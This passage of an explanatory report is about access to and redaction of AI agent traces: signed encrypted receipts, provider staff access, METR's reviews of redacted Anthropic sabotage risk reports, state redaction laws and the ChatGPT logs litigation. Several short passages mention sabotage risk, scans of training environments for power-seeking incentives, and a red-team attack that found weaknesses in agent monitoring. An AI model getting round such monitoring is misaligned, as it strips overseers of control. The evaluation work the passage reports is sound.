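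1. The issuer of the agent's authorisation token puts the owner's public encryption key in the token and signs it.
2. The agent sends its query with the token. The service checks the token, runs the query and writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and SHA-256 digests of the query and the reply.
3. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs the result with its own key and submits it to a public log.
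4. The owner hashes the token, asks the log for every entry with that hash, checks the signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

The agent can't redirect the receipts by swapping in another encryption key, because this would break the issuer's signature. That protection fails if the operator issues the tokens, so the owner should control the issuer or choose an independent one.

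The log operator can't read the receipts, but it can see which service signed each one and which entries share a token hash. For example, the operator could tell that one agent had called a clinic's booking service forty times in a week, but not what the agent had asked. Anyone who has the token can search the log in the same way.

The owner can't read the phone number in a receipt either, because the receipt contains only a digest of the reply. To learn what R3 contained, the owner needs the operator's trace and can check it against the digest. The digest has no salt, but encryption stops outsiders from testing guesses against it, at least until a quantum computer can break that encryption. Sello would not issue a receipt for R1 or R2, because the agent read a local file and ran a local program.

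If the owner loses the private key, all past receipts become unreadable. Figuera leaves key recovery out of the first version, but the owner could split the key among several people as described above. Figuera also warns that an inclusion proof doesn't show that the log returned every matching receipt. A log that holds twenty matching receipts could return only ten, and those ten would all pass every check. To guard against this, the owner could download the entire log or have services submit receipts to several independent logs.

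Receipts require little storage or computation. Each one takes 467 bytes and adds about 0.45 milliseconds of processing to a call, and an owner can check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. The main obstacle is that every service has to choose to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

A possible extension would encrypt each receipt to a regulator as well as to the owner, so the regulator could read it without the owner's cooperation. Nobody has built this. A thief who stole the regulator's key could read the receipts of every agent under its authority, so the regulator would have good reason to split that key too.

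### What model providers' staff may read

A company that uses an outside model also gives the provider a copy of much of the trace. Providers' terms usually let staff read stored text in certain cases. In 2025, OpenAI's API terms allowed authorised employees to read it for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and allowed outside contractors to read it to look for misuse. Anthropic said its staff could not read consumer conversations by default, with exceptions for feedback users chose to send and for enforcing its usage policies. Google warned users of its Gemini app that human reviewers, some from other companies, read a sample of chats.

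Providers often revise these terms, so a company should keep a copy of the version in force when each agent ran. It should also check whether consumer or business terms apply to a coding agent, since employees may log in with personal accounts.

Users may not realise how many people these terms cover. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their claim that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The claim has not yet gone to trial.

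### Evaluators who read unredacted reports

The AI evaluator METR has read confidential material from several AI companies and commented on what the companies left out of their public reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. Redacted agent traces raise the same problem as these reports, since the public can't see what was removed from either.

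METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains how METR judged the redactions in a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. The public version omits five passages and gives a reason for each. METR considered what kind of text was missing, whether the stated reason was right, whether Anthropic's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

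Anthropic labelled four of the five redacted passages as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR thought the label should also mention operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic to some extent and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

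Anthropic also privately answered more than two dozen questions, and some answers changed METR's assessment. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives that might encourage a model to seek power. It gave METR more details about the results and the human review, and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments. METR then downgraded a "significant" issue to a "minor" one. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published such answers, so its verdict on the five redactions covers only part of what the public couldn't see.

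Anthropic could redact METR's review and veto its publication. The only redaction was a rewording of one minor point about how training had changed between models. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

Evaluators can also work with a company's systems directly. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched (METR, 2026). Testing systems this way gives much stronger evidence than reading a report, but it also shows an outsider where the monitoring is weak.

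Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could redact their own confidential information but had no right to approve the public report. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR saying so, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and then left.

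The report states that, except where noted, the companies removed no other information that was important to METR's conclusions. METR admits that it decided what counted as important, and that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for future evaluations has a reason to contest fewer redactions.

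### Redaction rules in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety documents. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing what it protects, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

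SB 53 doesn't cover ordinary agent traces, but its redaction rule resembles a redaction receipt without the digest. If an investigator asks for a removed paragraph in the fourth year, they can't use the published document to verify that the company is handing over the original. A company could fix this by publishing a salted commitment to each removed passage, but the law doesn't require that. It also doesn't require an outside evaluator to read the full text.

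The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter about access. The state's attorney general could ask to see a developer's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required, and the developer had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53, so New York's redaction rules should end up similar.

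### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

The publishers suing OpenAI wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. They asked for 120 million stored conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding conversations from business customers and API users.

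OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and in November 2025 ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. In a memorandum to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosing this much was disproportionate to the needs of the case, and that Wang had called users' privacy concerns "sincere" but minimised them.

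Wang relied on three safeguards, according to the National Law Review: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that restricts how the parties can use the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. He found the privacy interest weaker than in an earlier wiretap case because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the ordinary course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure.

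The parties had agreed that only the Times' lawyers and experts would see the data, but commentators disagreed about how well these safeguards protect users. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* saw almost no threat of re-identification, since litigators have no reason to look for individual users. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that much of almost any "anonymized" dataset can be linked back to individuals with a little work.

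The experiments on Anthropic's interviews showed that the commentary is right about the data, so users are protected mainly by the limit on who may read the logs. That limit binds the lawyers and experts, but it wouldn't stop a thief who broke into a law firm's computers.

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. It had used an AI redaction tool, to which it added its own layers, and called the result "intentionally robust". At a hearing in January, Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs say that even this version hides some of their names and web domains, which makes it harder to search for their articles.

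The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations in the sample, some because it had deleted the originals and others because of a processing error. If OpenAI had anchored a Merkle root for the sampled conversations when the parties drew the sample, everyone could have seen which ones had been replaced.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. The parties were to discuss privacy protections for them in a confidential settlement conference (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). The plaintiffs say that OpenAI had removed identifying details from 78 million conversations for its own tests by June 2023, but later told the court that preparing 20 million would be hard.

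In July, the publishers filed their sanctions motion, asking the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, systematic copying of their work. OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The public copy of the motion blacks out much of the testimony it relies on, so outsiders can't judge some of the main accusations. Rijo (*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers were still awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide all or part of the case without a trial.

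Few people could afford to get access through a lawsuit. The Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). A small business that wants to check whether an agent changed its customer records needs a right of access in its contract.

### Whether to add independent readers

People who want independent readers argue that operators choose what to redact and can benefit from hiding failures. The ChatGPT dispute gives this argument some support, since OpenAI's first redactions made the evidence useless to its opponents, whether or not OpenAI intended that. Critics answer that each added reader is another way for secrets to leak. In the Cursor incident, the attacker got in with an access key that Cursor had given to a supplier.

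Supporters reply that an auditor can read records through a gateway or in a reading room without keeping a copy. They can also point out that in the Cursor, Together AI and OpenRouter cases, attackers took data from companies that stored or processed it in their normal business, and no auditor was involved. That is weak evidence that auditors are safe, because few hold agent traces yet.

The critics' best reply is that many claims, such as the test result in R2, can be checked without reading the secrets. METR found that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, though it could judge this only because it had read the full text. The finding suggests that a carefully redacted copy is often enough.

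A sensible compromise gives outsiders no routine access to raw traces but lets the customer and an independent custodian open a disputed record together without the operator's consent. In the five-record trace, they would probably never need the password in R1. They might need to open R3 if a later command changed a customer's phone number and the redacted copy didn't show whose it was.
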